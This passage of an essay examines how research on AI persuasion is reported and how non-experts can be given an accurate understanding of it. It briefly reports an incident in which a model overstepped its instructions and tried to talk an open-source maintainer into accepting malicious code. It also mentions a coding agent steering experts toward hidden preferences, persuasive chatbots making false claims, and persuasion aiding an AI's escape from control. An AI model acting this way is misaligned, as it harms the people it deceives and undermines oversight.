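Earlier research had a similar reception. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* covered the December 2025 experiments and invited readers to forget door knocks and phone banks. Krywko's (2025) Ars Technica article, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, had a calmer headline but opened with Sam Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion. Headlines have no room to explain methods, but they could include a short qualifier such as "in text chats".

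### What "three times more effective" leaves out

The most repeated figure from the contest is about donations to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June that AI was "nearly 3x" more effective than professional canvassers, and in November that it was "more than 3x". Faisal's subtitle changed this to raising "three times more for charity", which is a different claim.

The ratio compares what each persuader added to the gifts of a control group that had a neutral chat. In the November version, canvassers added 6.6 pence to the average gift and AI added 21.3 pence, out of a £1 bonus. To find out how much more money AI raised in total, we would also need the control group's average gift, which the main text of the paper doesn't give. The answer changes a lot with the figure we assume:

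| Control group's average gift (invented) | Average after a canvasser | Average after AI | AI's total compared with the canvassers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5p | 11.6p | 26.3p | 2.3 times |
| 20p | 26.6p | 41.3p | 1.6 times |
| 40p | 46.6p | 61.3p | 1.3 times |

The ratio also depends heavily on the canvassers' uncertain effect, which in the June version could have been as low as zero. If it was close to zero, AI could have been 50 times as effective only because the canvassers had achieved almost nothing. "About 15 pence more per pound" is less exciting but avoids this problem.

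Linch complains that the paper "overstates its own results substantially" on this point, because giving away part of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. The criticism is fair of the abstract, which describes the donations as "consequential real-world behavior", though Hackenburg and colleagues call the decision low-stakes later in the paper.

### How small changes in wording become large claims

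Some writers present a laboratory result as an effect on the world. Clark wrote that "if AI can out-persuade us, those who control AI can change society". This assumes that people will talk to the AI at all. Yale researchers used Facebook advertisements to offer 8,000 people a small payment for discussing politics with an AI, and only 73 of them, fewer than 1%, got as far as a second exchange. This account comes from Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese essay about Science's August 2026 news feature *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?*

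Tadepalli makes the opposite mistake. He asks whether persuasion in studies carries over to the real world and answers with a flat "no". His evidence comes from elections and social media, where a small effect could easily go unnoticed.

People can also mistake an average effect for an effect on everyone. According to Huxiu, the Science feature opens with a 45-year-old British woman who rated her support for tougher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads at 0 out of 100. After a conversation with Claude, in which it made many inaccurate claims, she rated it at 84.7. Her change was more than six times the average effect. Just over half of the people who began by opposing the AI's position did not end up supporting it, but a reader who remembers only her story will expect a chatbot to reverse almost anybody's opinion. Huxiu's writer went further than the feature and claimed that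 nobody can resist so many arguments at once.

People can just as easily overlook the difference between changing opinions and changing actions. Faisal wrote that AI is better than professional persuaders at changing what people think, getting them to sign a petition and getting them to give money. But the petition experiments compared AI with a neutral chat, not with human persuaders, so they can't show whether a good campaigner would have collected more signatures.

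People who retold the findings early also couldn't say how long the effect lasted, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run their follow-up survey until September. In December, Faisal reported that 36% to 42% of the change in an older experiment remained after a month. In the contest with experts, only about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Huxiu's writer, who admits to overwhelming people with arguments himself, recalls a colleague who left his office convinced, then thought it over at his own desk and decided he had been led round in circles.

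The same writer describes being persuaded as merely giving up after being drowned in information, which makes persuasion sound like manipulation. That goes beyond the evidence, since people in the contest said they found the AI's arguments strong and learned from them. Stafford, by contrast, is too reassuring. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, he calls persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness" because arguments must ultimately rest on what people can reasonably claim about reality. But in the contest, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, so people can feel well informed after hearing many false claims.

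Even a correct count of an AI's false claims needs to be compared with the error rate of the messages it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. If a chatbot that gets a fifth of its claims wrong replaces leaflets that get a third wrong, voters may end up better informed.

### Subliminal advertising and Cambridge Analytica

People have believed in irresistible persuasion before. In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a New Jersey cinema screen, too briefly for the audience to notice. He said that Coca-Cola sales had risen by about 18% and popcorn sales by more than half. Vicary had a company to sell the technique, and he did not publish his data. The story alarmed the public and politicians, and broadcasters in several countries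 banned the practice. In 1962 Vicary told the magazine Advertising Age that he had collected too little data for it to mean anything.

*The Cargo-Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) describes a 1958 test in which Canada's public broadcaster flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a popular Sunday night programme. Telephone use did not rise. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, nearly 500 wrote in and none got it right, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty. They had apparently heard about the cinema and noticed the feelings they expected.

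Others besides Vicary profited too. By the early 1990s, according to Pratkanis, Americans were spending more than $50 million a year on self-help tapes with supposed subliminal messages. Such messages do seem to have a small effect. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the name of a brand of iced tea at people in a laboratory and found that this made them more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty.

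The Cambridge Analytica case was different because the wrongdoing was real. By Facebook's estimate, the consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted in 2016 that it had four or five thousand pieces of data on every American adult and used personality profiles to target voters. When the story broke in 2018, many people concluded that the company had found a way to control elections.

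The evidence that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles swayed voters was poor. In 2017, the company's executives conceded to the New York Times that they hadn't used the profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. The UK's data protection regulator examined the company's files and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that people inside the company had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

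Nix benefited from the exaggeration while it brought in clients. His critics could use it too, since blaming a lost election on a secret weapon is more comfortable than blaming an unpopular candidate. But the belief that the company controlled minds drew attention away from the privacy violation, which would have been just as wrong if the company had persuaded nobody.

Altman and Musk both run companies that sell chatbots, so their forecasts also make their products sound powerful. This doesn't make the forecasts insincere or wrong. Researchers and safety organisations also gain attention from alarm, and a company that wants to avoid regulation can gain by playing down the danger.

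Huxiu reports the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's reminder that every new communication technology has brought similar panics, most of them exaggerated. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but not to ignore it when it arrives. The comparison with Vicary is limited because his claim rested on a press conference, whereas randomised experiments with thousands of participants support the claim that AI can persuade people. Both cases do, however, involve the same leap, from changing some people's choices to controlling the public.

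### Why other people seem easier to persuade

Most people think the media influence others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the "third-person effect" in 1983. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese aircraft dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. There was no sign that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but their white officers withdrew the unit the next day because the leaflets had made them doubt their men.

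The effect has several plausible causes. People like to think they are hard to fool. They also know the reasons for their own opinions, or think they do, but see only the result when a neighbour changes his mind. A shopper may remember the hundreds of advertisements she ignored and forget where she first heard of the brand in her basket.

Any one person who believes they are harder to persuade than average may be right, but most people can't be. The experts who worked with Anthropic's coding agent mostly followed its hidden preferences, and more than half considered the resulting recommendation more their own than the agent's. Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not help people resist it much either. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues cited research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

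The third-person effect, people's tendency to see others as more easily influenced than themselves, distorts their judgement of the risk to society. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed people in the UK and the US. The best predictor of how dangerous respondents considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable to it they thought others were, particularly distant strangers. Those who worried more were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation. These surveys can't prove that the belief causes the worry, but they suggest that some of the fear comes from a low opinion of other people.

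The belief that other people are more easily influenced than oneself can also affect policy. Gunther (1995), in *Overrating the X-Rating*, found that Americans who thought pornography had a worse effect on others than on themselves were more likely to support restricting it. A government that holds this belief about its citizens may shield them from AI persuasion when it could instead help them recognise it.

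The same belief makes individuals careless. A man who is sure that chatbots will mislead his elderly parents may never ask why he chose the broadband deal a chatbot recommended. Musk's post is unusual because he counted himself among the people at risk.

### The costs of alarm and reassurance

Warnings about false information can make people doubt true information too. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They showed people fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation, or news coverage of it. Each lowered belief in false statements but also made true statements seem less credible.

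This trade-off is worst where most of what people see is accurate. Suppose a woman reads 100 news stories in a month, of which 95 are accurate and five are false. If a warning makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe each story, she will reject, on average, 9.5 more accurate stories and only 0.5 more false ones. A warning would do better if it helped her tell accurate stories from false ones, which "AI can make you believe anything" does not do.

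Those experiments concerned misinformation, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings on persuasive AI. But such warnings could plausibly have the same effect, and that would do additional harm. Chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and someone who thinks every chatbot is a manipulator may dismiss an accurate correction. Also, if campaigners announce that AI will decide an election and nothing visible happens, people may ignore later warnings based on better evidence.

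Reassurance has a different weakness, because even an accurate claim can be out of date a year later. A meta-analysis of studies found by May 2025 concluded that language models and people were about equally persuasive. AI won the contest with experts, which began that October. The newer experiments also used longer conversations and better instructions, so improved models don't explain the whole change. But a minister who relied on the earlier average in 2026 would have underestimated what AI could do.

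Not everyone thinks the ability is changing quickly. A third commenter in the online discussion saw no progress in superpersuasion since GPT-4o, arguing that developers can't train for it because they have no easy way to measure whether a reply persuaded anyone. Some evidence supports this, since commercial models gained little from a second model that picked their most persuasive replies. However, Clark reports that the strongest persuaders in the contest were two Claude Opus models, ahead of GPT-4o, so progress hasn't stopped. Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist, thinks people's persuadability may already be close to its ceiling. If he is right, reassuring explanations will stay accurate, but nobody has tested his idea over long relationships.

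The research is also slow. When Hackenburg and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026, the conversations in it were six to thirteen months old. Linch finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI is today, or even was three months ago, and thinks people understand this ability much less well than AI's skill at mathematics or hacking.

Meanwhile, AI systems have begun trying to persuade people without being asked. The AI Security Institute describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. One incident can't show how often this happens or how well it works. But a blanket assurance that AI persuasion doesn't work in the real world would lead people to overlook incidents like this.

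Whether it is worse to be too alarmed or too reassured depends on who is deciding. Too much alarm is probably worse for someone deciding whether to believe a news report, because most of the news they see is accurate and few of the arguments they meet come from a persuasive chatbot. Too much reassurance is worse for a government or an AI company deciding whether to keep testing new models. An unnecessary experiment wastes some money if AI's ability to persuade has stalled, but if it hasn't, the people who skipped the experiment may find out only after someone has used the model.

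## How can non-experts be given an accurate understanding?

Non-experts can understand persuasive AI accurately from a few plain numbers if they also learn who took part in the experiments, what kind of conversation the participants had and how long the effect lasted. Advice on presenting such numbers comes mostly from research on health and official statistics, because few experiments have tested explanations of AI. Some kinds of understanding also make people harder to persuade. In recent experiments, telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them roughly halved its effect on their political opinions, but telling them only that it was an AI made no difference.

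### Counts and ratios

A ratio can make a small effect sound large. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, which a campaigner can describe either as cutting the risk of dying from the disease by 25% or as saving one woman in 1,000. Both descriptions are true if screening lowers deaths from four in 1,000 to three.

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested the two styles on visitors to the BBC News website. For a day in March 2019, the site showed visitors one of two versions of a story linking mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version said that about 19 in 100 people who rarely ate mushrooms had the condition, compared with 9 in 100 who ate them often. The other said only that mushrooms lowered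 the chances by 50%. Afterwards, 1,093 readers answered a short survey.

Readers of the 50% version had to guess the actual risks, and 97% of them guessed wrong. Their typical error was 11 in 100 for the higher risk and 6 in 100 for the lower one. People who had read the counts had a typical error of zero. Their task was easier because they only had to remember two numbers, which is a good reason to print the counts.

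Both groups found the story equally interesting and, on the whole, equally easy to understand. People can therefore feel well informed without knowing how large a risk is. Readers of the 50% version rated their understanding lower if the researchers had first asked them what the actual risks were. A writer who wants to test an explanation should ask readers for a number rather than ask whether the text was clear. These readers were unusual, though, because they had chosen to follow a link at the end of the story, and four in five had a degree.

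People also find "10 out of 100" easier to understand than "10%", according to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones. Drawings of 100 figures with some coloured in help further, even for people who are poor with numbers. The comparison between AI and expert persuaders suits this format. Hackenburg and colleagues report that of every 100 people who began by opposing a policy, 48 supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Most people can picture that more easily than a shift of 13 points on a scale.

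Counts can also mislead when they are reported without the size of the group they came from. Farmer and colleagues point out that "unemployment rises by 18,000" may sound more alarming than a rise of 0.1%. Similarly, "10,000 voters chatted with a campaign's AI" sounds less impressive once the reader knows that the campaign texted more than 1.1 million people.

### Uncertainty and caveats

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

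The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range hardly changed trust in the people who had produced the number, while the sentence lowered it by 0.21. In a further experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust. A small loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because an uncertain number deserves less trust.

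Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust more for forecasts than for measured results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single figure. A communicator can probably say that AI beat elite debaters by "between 3 and 6 points" without losing much trust. Admitting how little anyone knows about AI persuasion in 2030 might reduce trust more, but a confident forecast would be misleading.

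Caveats in press releases don't seem to make journalists less likely to cover the research. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* looked at press releases that claimed one thing caused another when the research had found only a correlation. Of those with a caveat, 63% (39 of 62) led to news stories, compared with 47% (171 of 366) of those without one. For releases giving health advice, the figures were 48% (14 of 29) with a caveat and 56% (89 of 159) without, a difference that could be due to chance. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* found no evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage.

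Those two studies were observational, but *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial, also concluded that careful wording is unlikely to harm news interest and can carry through into headlines. All three measured whether journalists covered a story, not whether the public read it. Based on these findings, a press officer has little reason to leave "in text chats" out of a headline about AI.

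### Experiments on explaining AI

Critics often object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, worded in either human or mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to most of the views they measured, such as whether AI will replace workers and whether safety testing is effective.

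The content of the articles mattered more. A separate group of 97 people read alarming articles, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Repeated exposure to descriptions of AI in human terms might still have an effect that a single reading doesn't. But a writer explaining persuasion should probably worry less about saying that a chatbot "tries to convince you" than about claiming that it will succeed.

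A live event can also change opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The median estimate of the probability, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Nobody knows the true probability, so the survey can't show whether the new estimates were more accurate.

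Both studies measured changes in opinion, not understanding. An experiment on explaining AI persuasion could ask readers how many of 100 opponents changed sides, how much of the effect lasted, and whether the result applies to people who refuse to talk. The researchers could then check the answers against the evidence. Until someone does this, the case for using counts and ranges to explain AI rests on the studies of health and unemployment.

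### Four comparisons

A familiar comparison can help people understand a risk. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people who saw a risk on a scale next to the risk from flu had 1.79 times the odds of reporting it correctly as people who read only text. Comparing a chatbot to a person or a machine is looser than comparing two risks of death, as that scale did, and readers may assume the chatbot shares features that it lacks.

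**A tireless, well-read canvasser** is the closest comparison for a single conversation with a chatbot. Both persuade by talking, answering objections and giving reasons. The comparison also fits the finding that AI did about as well as a prepared debater once it had to write at human speed. But "tireless" could mislead. AI's stamina affects how many people it can talk to, but it doesn't explain why AI won, because Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that their human persuaders became less effective over a run of conversations. "Well-read" might also suggest "reliable", but some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders. Canvassers also usually say whom they work for, which a chatbot may not do.

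The comparison with **a chess engine** conveys that a machine can beat champions at a defined task without being good at anything else. But a chess engine beats practically every human in almost every game, whereas just over half of the people who opposed the AI's position still did not support it afterwards. A chess engine would also still win if it had to wait a minute and a half before each move, while the AI persuader lost its lead when held to human limits. The comparison also casts the listener as an opponent who is bound to lose, although a listener can leave, ask a friend or be right to change their mind.

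The advertising industry is the best comparison for the effect of AI persuasion on a whole society. Advertisers know that an effect too small to notice in one customer can be worth a lot across millions, and that even the best advertisement is useless if nobody sees it. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that digital messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. But unlike a chatbot, an advertisement can't answer questions. People also usually recognise an advertisement, whereas someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy thinks they are getting advice.

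**A hypnotist** is the worst of the four comparisons. Hypnosis suggests a hidden technique that bypasses a person's reasoning, but AI was most successful when it argued openly and at length. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments, partly because the subject seldom came up in those weeks. The comparison is right that willing participants make the task easier, but few listeners will take that from it, since most people associate hypnosis with losing control.

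A speaker with time for two comparisons could use a canvasser to explain what a conversation with a persuasive AI is like, and the advertising industry to explain how small effects add up.

### Do labels and warnings protect people?

Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them.

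Some earlier studies seemed to find the opposite. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. But people can judge an argument weak and still change their minds because of it.

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of notice on 1,500 UK adults, who all talked to the same persuasive chatbot:

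| What people saw | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing from the plain notice, since at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Learning the chatbot's aim gave them a reason to argue back. But this kind of notice depends on the chatbot's owner disclosing that aim honestly, which a fraudster won't do.

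A general warning avoids that problem. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which some participants were told that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 46%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for brought no clear further benefit. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

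That 46% is itself a ratio. When Orchinik and Rand pooled all their warnings, the reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't changed opinions much to begin with. The researchers also didn't test whether the warning made people resist accurate corrections, and the warning might have less effect if people saw it every day.

Warnings don't work against every kind of influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no warning, but were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. The warning also didn't stop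 them from feeling understood, and that feeling may be how flattery works. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues warned customers about a chatbot's sponsored books, and more than half still picked one.

### Teaching people in advance

Another approach is to teach people how manipulation works before they encounter it. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that a weak dose of a misleading argument could build resistance to stronger ones, much as a vaccine does, and he called this inoculation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw short videos on tactics such as scapegoating and emotional language.

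van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tried this on Instagram. They showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 UK users and gave a quiz to 806 people, some of whom had seen it. Those who had were 21 percentage points better at spotting manipulation in a news headline, and the benefit lasted five months.

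*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which lessons on emotional manipulation helped participants recognise it. The lessons helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used headlines and posts, so it may not apply to chatbots, which can mix helpful and manipulative replies in one conversation.

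The usual lessons also target the wrong tactics. In the contest with experts, AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false. Someone who has learned to look for fear and scapegoating may not be wary of a calm reply full of statistics. A lesson on AI persuasion should instead teach people to ask who set up the chatbot and what it has left out, and to check one or two of the claims that matter most to them.

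Learning how chatbots work may help as well. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the player acts as a language model going through training. They compared 141 people who played it with 133 who watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel. The players had 42% lower odds of complying, a result that only just reached statistical significance. They also rated their own understanding of AI more highly, but that didn't explain the lower odds. The chatbot was less successful even when raising money for charity, so the game may have made people harder to persuade of anything.

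### Live demonstrations

A demonstration can show people that AI persuasion looks like an ordinary argument with an unusually well-prepared opponent, but it can also badly mislead them about how often AI persuasion works. Suppose a presenter has five opponents of a policy each talk to a chatbot. If each has a 48% chance of ending up in favour, as in the contest with experts, the chance that at least one does is about 96% (1 − 0.52⁵), so a presenter who shows only a successful conversation will almost always have one to show. A presenter who tries just one person on stage will fail slightly more often than not, and the audience may conclude that AI can't persuade anyone.

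A fairer demonstration would involve the whole audience. The presenter announces the policy in advance, everyone rates it privately, and a random half of the audience talks to a persuasive chatbot while the rest discuss something neutral. Everyone then rates the policy again, and the presenter shows all the ratings, including those that didn't change. With 40 people, the result would still be imprecise. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured effect would typically be about 6 points too high or too low, so the presenter should also show the results of a large study.

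The presenter could also have the same chatbot argue for the policy with one half of the room and against it with the other. If both halves move towards the side they heard, the audience will have seen that a convincing argument isn't proof of a correct conclusion. The presenter and audience could also check three claims from a transcript together, which would take a few minutes and show how long checking all 37 would take.

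A demonstration of this kind can't show how AI persuasion works in ordinary life, because the audience has come to listen. Presenters should tell people beforehand that a chatbot will try to change their minds, and should give them the other side before they leave. The warning will probably weaken the effect, judging by the experiments on warnings, but a presenter who withheld it would be manipulating the audience.

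### The contest with experts in 150 words

The advice above can be applied to the contest that Hackenburg and colleagues first reported in June 2026. For a general reader, it might become:

> AI chatbots changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did in a British study released in 2026. Paid volunteers exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a chatbot or a person who argued for a policy. Compared with a chat on another subject, the chatbots raised support for the policy by an average of about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the debaters raised it by about 8. Just over half of those who began by opposing the policy still didn't support it after talking to a chatbot. The chatbots lost their lead when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as people. Some of the chatbots' claims were false, and the volunteers were bad at noticing. Five to ten months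 later, only about 2 of the 13 points remained. The study didn't test speech, voting, or people who would refuse such a conversation.

Each sentence heads off a particular mistake:

| Sentence | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| AI chatbots changed people's opinions… | "Opinions" keeps readers from assuming that people also acted differently. "In a British study released in 2026" keeps one result from becoming a permanent fact about all AI. |
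| Paid volunteers typed… | Readers might otherwise imagine a phone call, a single post, or a voter who never asked to talk. |
| On a scale from 0 to 100… | "Average" shows that not everyone moved by 13 points. The chat on another subject removes changes that would have happened anyway. The debaters' 8 points show that skilled people are persuasive too. |
| Just over half of those who began by opposing… | Without this, 13 points could sound like the power to convince anybody. |
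| The chatbots lost their lead… | This gives an ordinary reason for the result, so readers don't have to imagine a secret technique. |
| Some of the chatbots' claims were false… | Readers might otherwise think that the chatbots won because they were right. |
| Five to ten months later… | This corrects the impression that people changed their minds for good. |
| The study didn't test speech, voting… | This stops readers from applying the result to telephone calls, elections or people who ignore campaign texts. |

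The word "opinions" matters because, in Hackenburg and colleagues' second petition experiment, the strategies that left people feeling they had learned the most also changed their opinions the most, but didn't clearly get more signatures.

The explanation gives the effects in points because saying the chatbots were "55% more persuasive" than the debaters would be true but would not show how far either of them moved people. It leaves out the donation test because that was a separate experiment, with different people and a different measure, and would take several sentences to explain.

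One possible single-sentence version is "In text chats, AI chatbots changed paid volunteers' opinions more than champion debaters did, but most of the effect had faded five to ten months later." This includes the setting, the people involved and the fading, but leaves out the size of the effect, so "more" could mean 1 point or 50. It also leaves out the false claims, the opponents who held out and the reason AI won, so readers could still imagine a mysterious power. If there is room for one more clause, it should probably explain that AI won by writing more and faster.

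### May a warning play on people's emotions?

There are good arguments for frightening people a little when explaining the risk. Numbers on a scale from 0 to 100 rarely move anyone, and a dull account can mislead too, by making a serious risk feel trivial. Appealing to emotion isn't manipulative in itself, because fear of a real danger can be reasonable. Sticking to facts doesn't guarantee honesty, since AI can mislead people with carefully chosen true statements.

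Stories can also make distant risks feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that uses AI to help people imagine how a policy could affect their own lives, and it had this effect in two experiments. However, some participants focused on their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. The paper also acknowledges that such a tool could make an invented risk feel as personal as a real one.

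The main argument against emotive warnings is that if a technique works equally well for true and false dangers, the audience's fear is no evidence that the danger is real. People who learn to judge AI by how frightened they feel will also be easier to manipulate, including by anyone who wants to frighten them about something else. A safety group that secretly used the methods it warned about would also risk a backlash if this came out. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a chatbot's aim and instructions, people thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties.

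A reasonable test of a technique is whether the communicator could explain it to the audience without spoiling it. For example, a speaker might tell the story of a British woman whose support for tougher penalties for protesters rose from 0 to 84.7 after she talked to Claude, and add, "I chose her because she changed her mind far more than most people did." The story still holds attention, and the audience learns that her case is unusual. If the speaker had presented her as typical, explaining why she was chosen would undo the effect.

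The public will have to judge persuasive AI for years, as models and evidence change, and people need to be able to revise their views in either direction. This weakens the argument, which some people will make, that the stakes justify exaggeration, particularly if persuasive AI could help a system escape human control. That argument is strongest in an emergency, when people must act before they can weigh the evidence.
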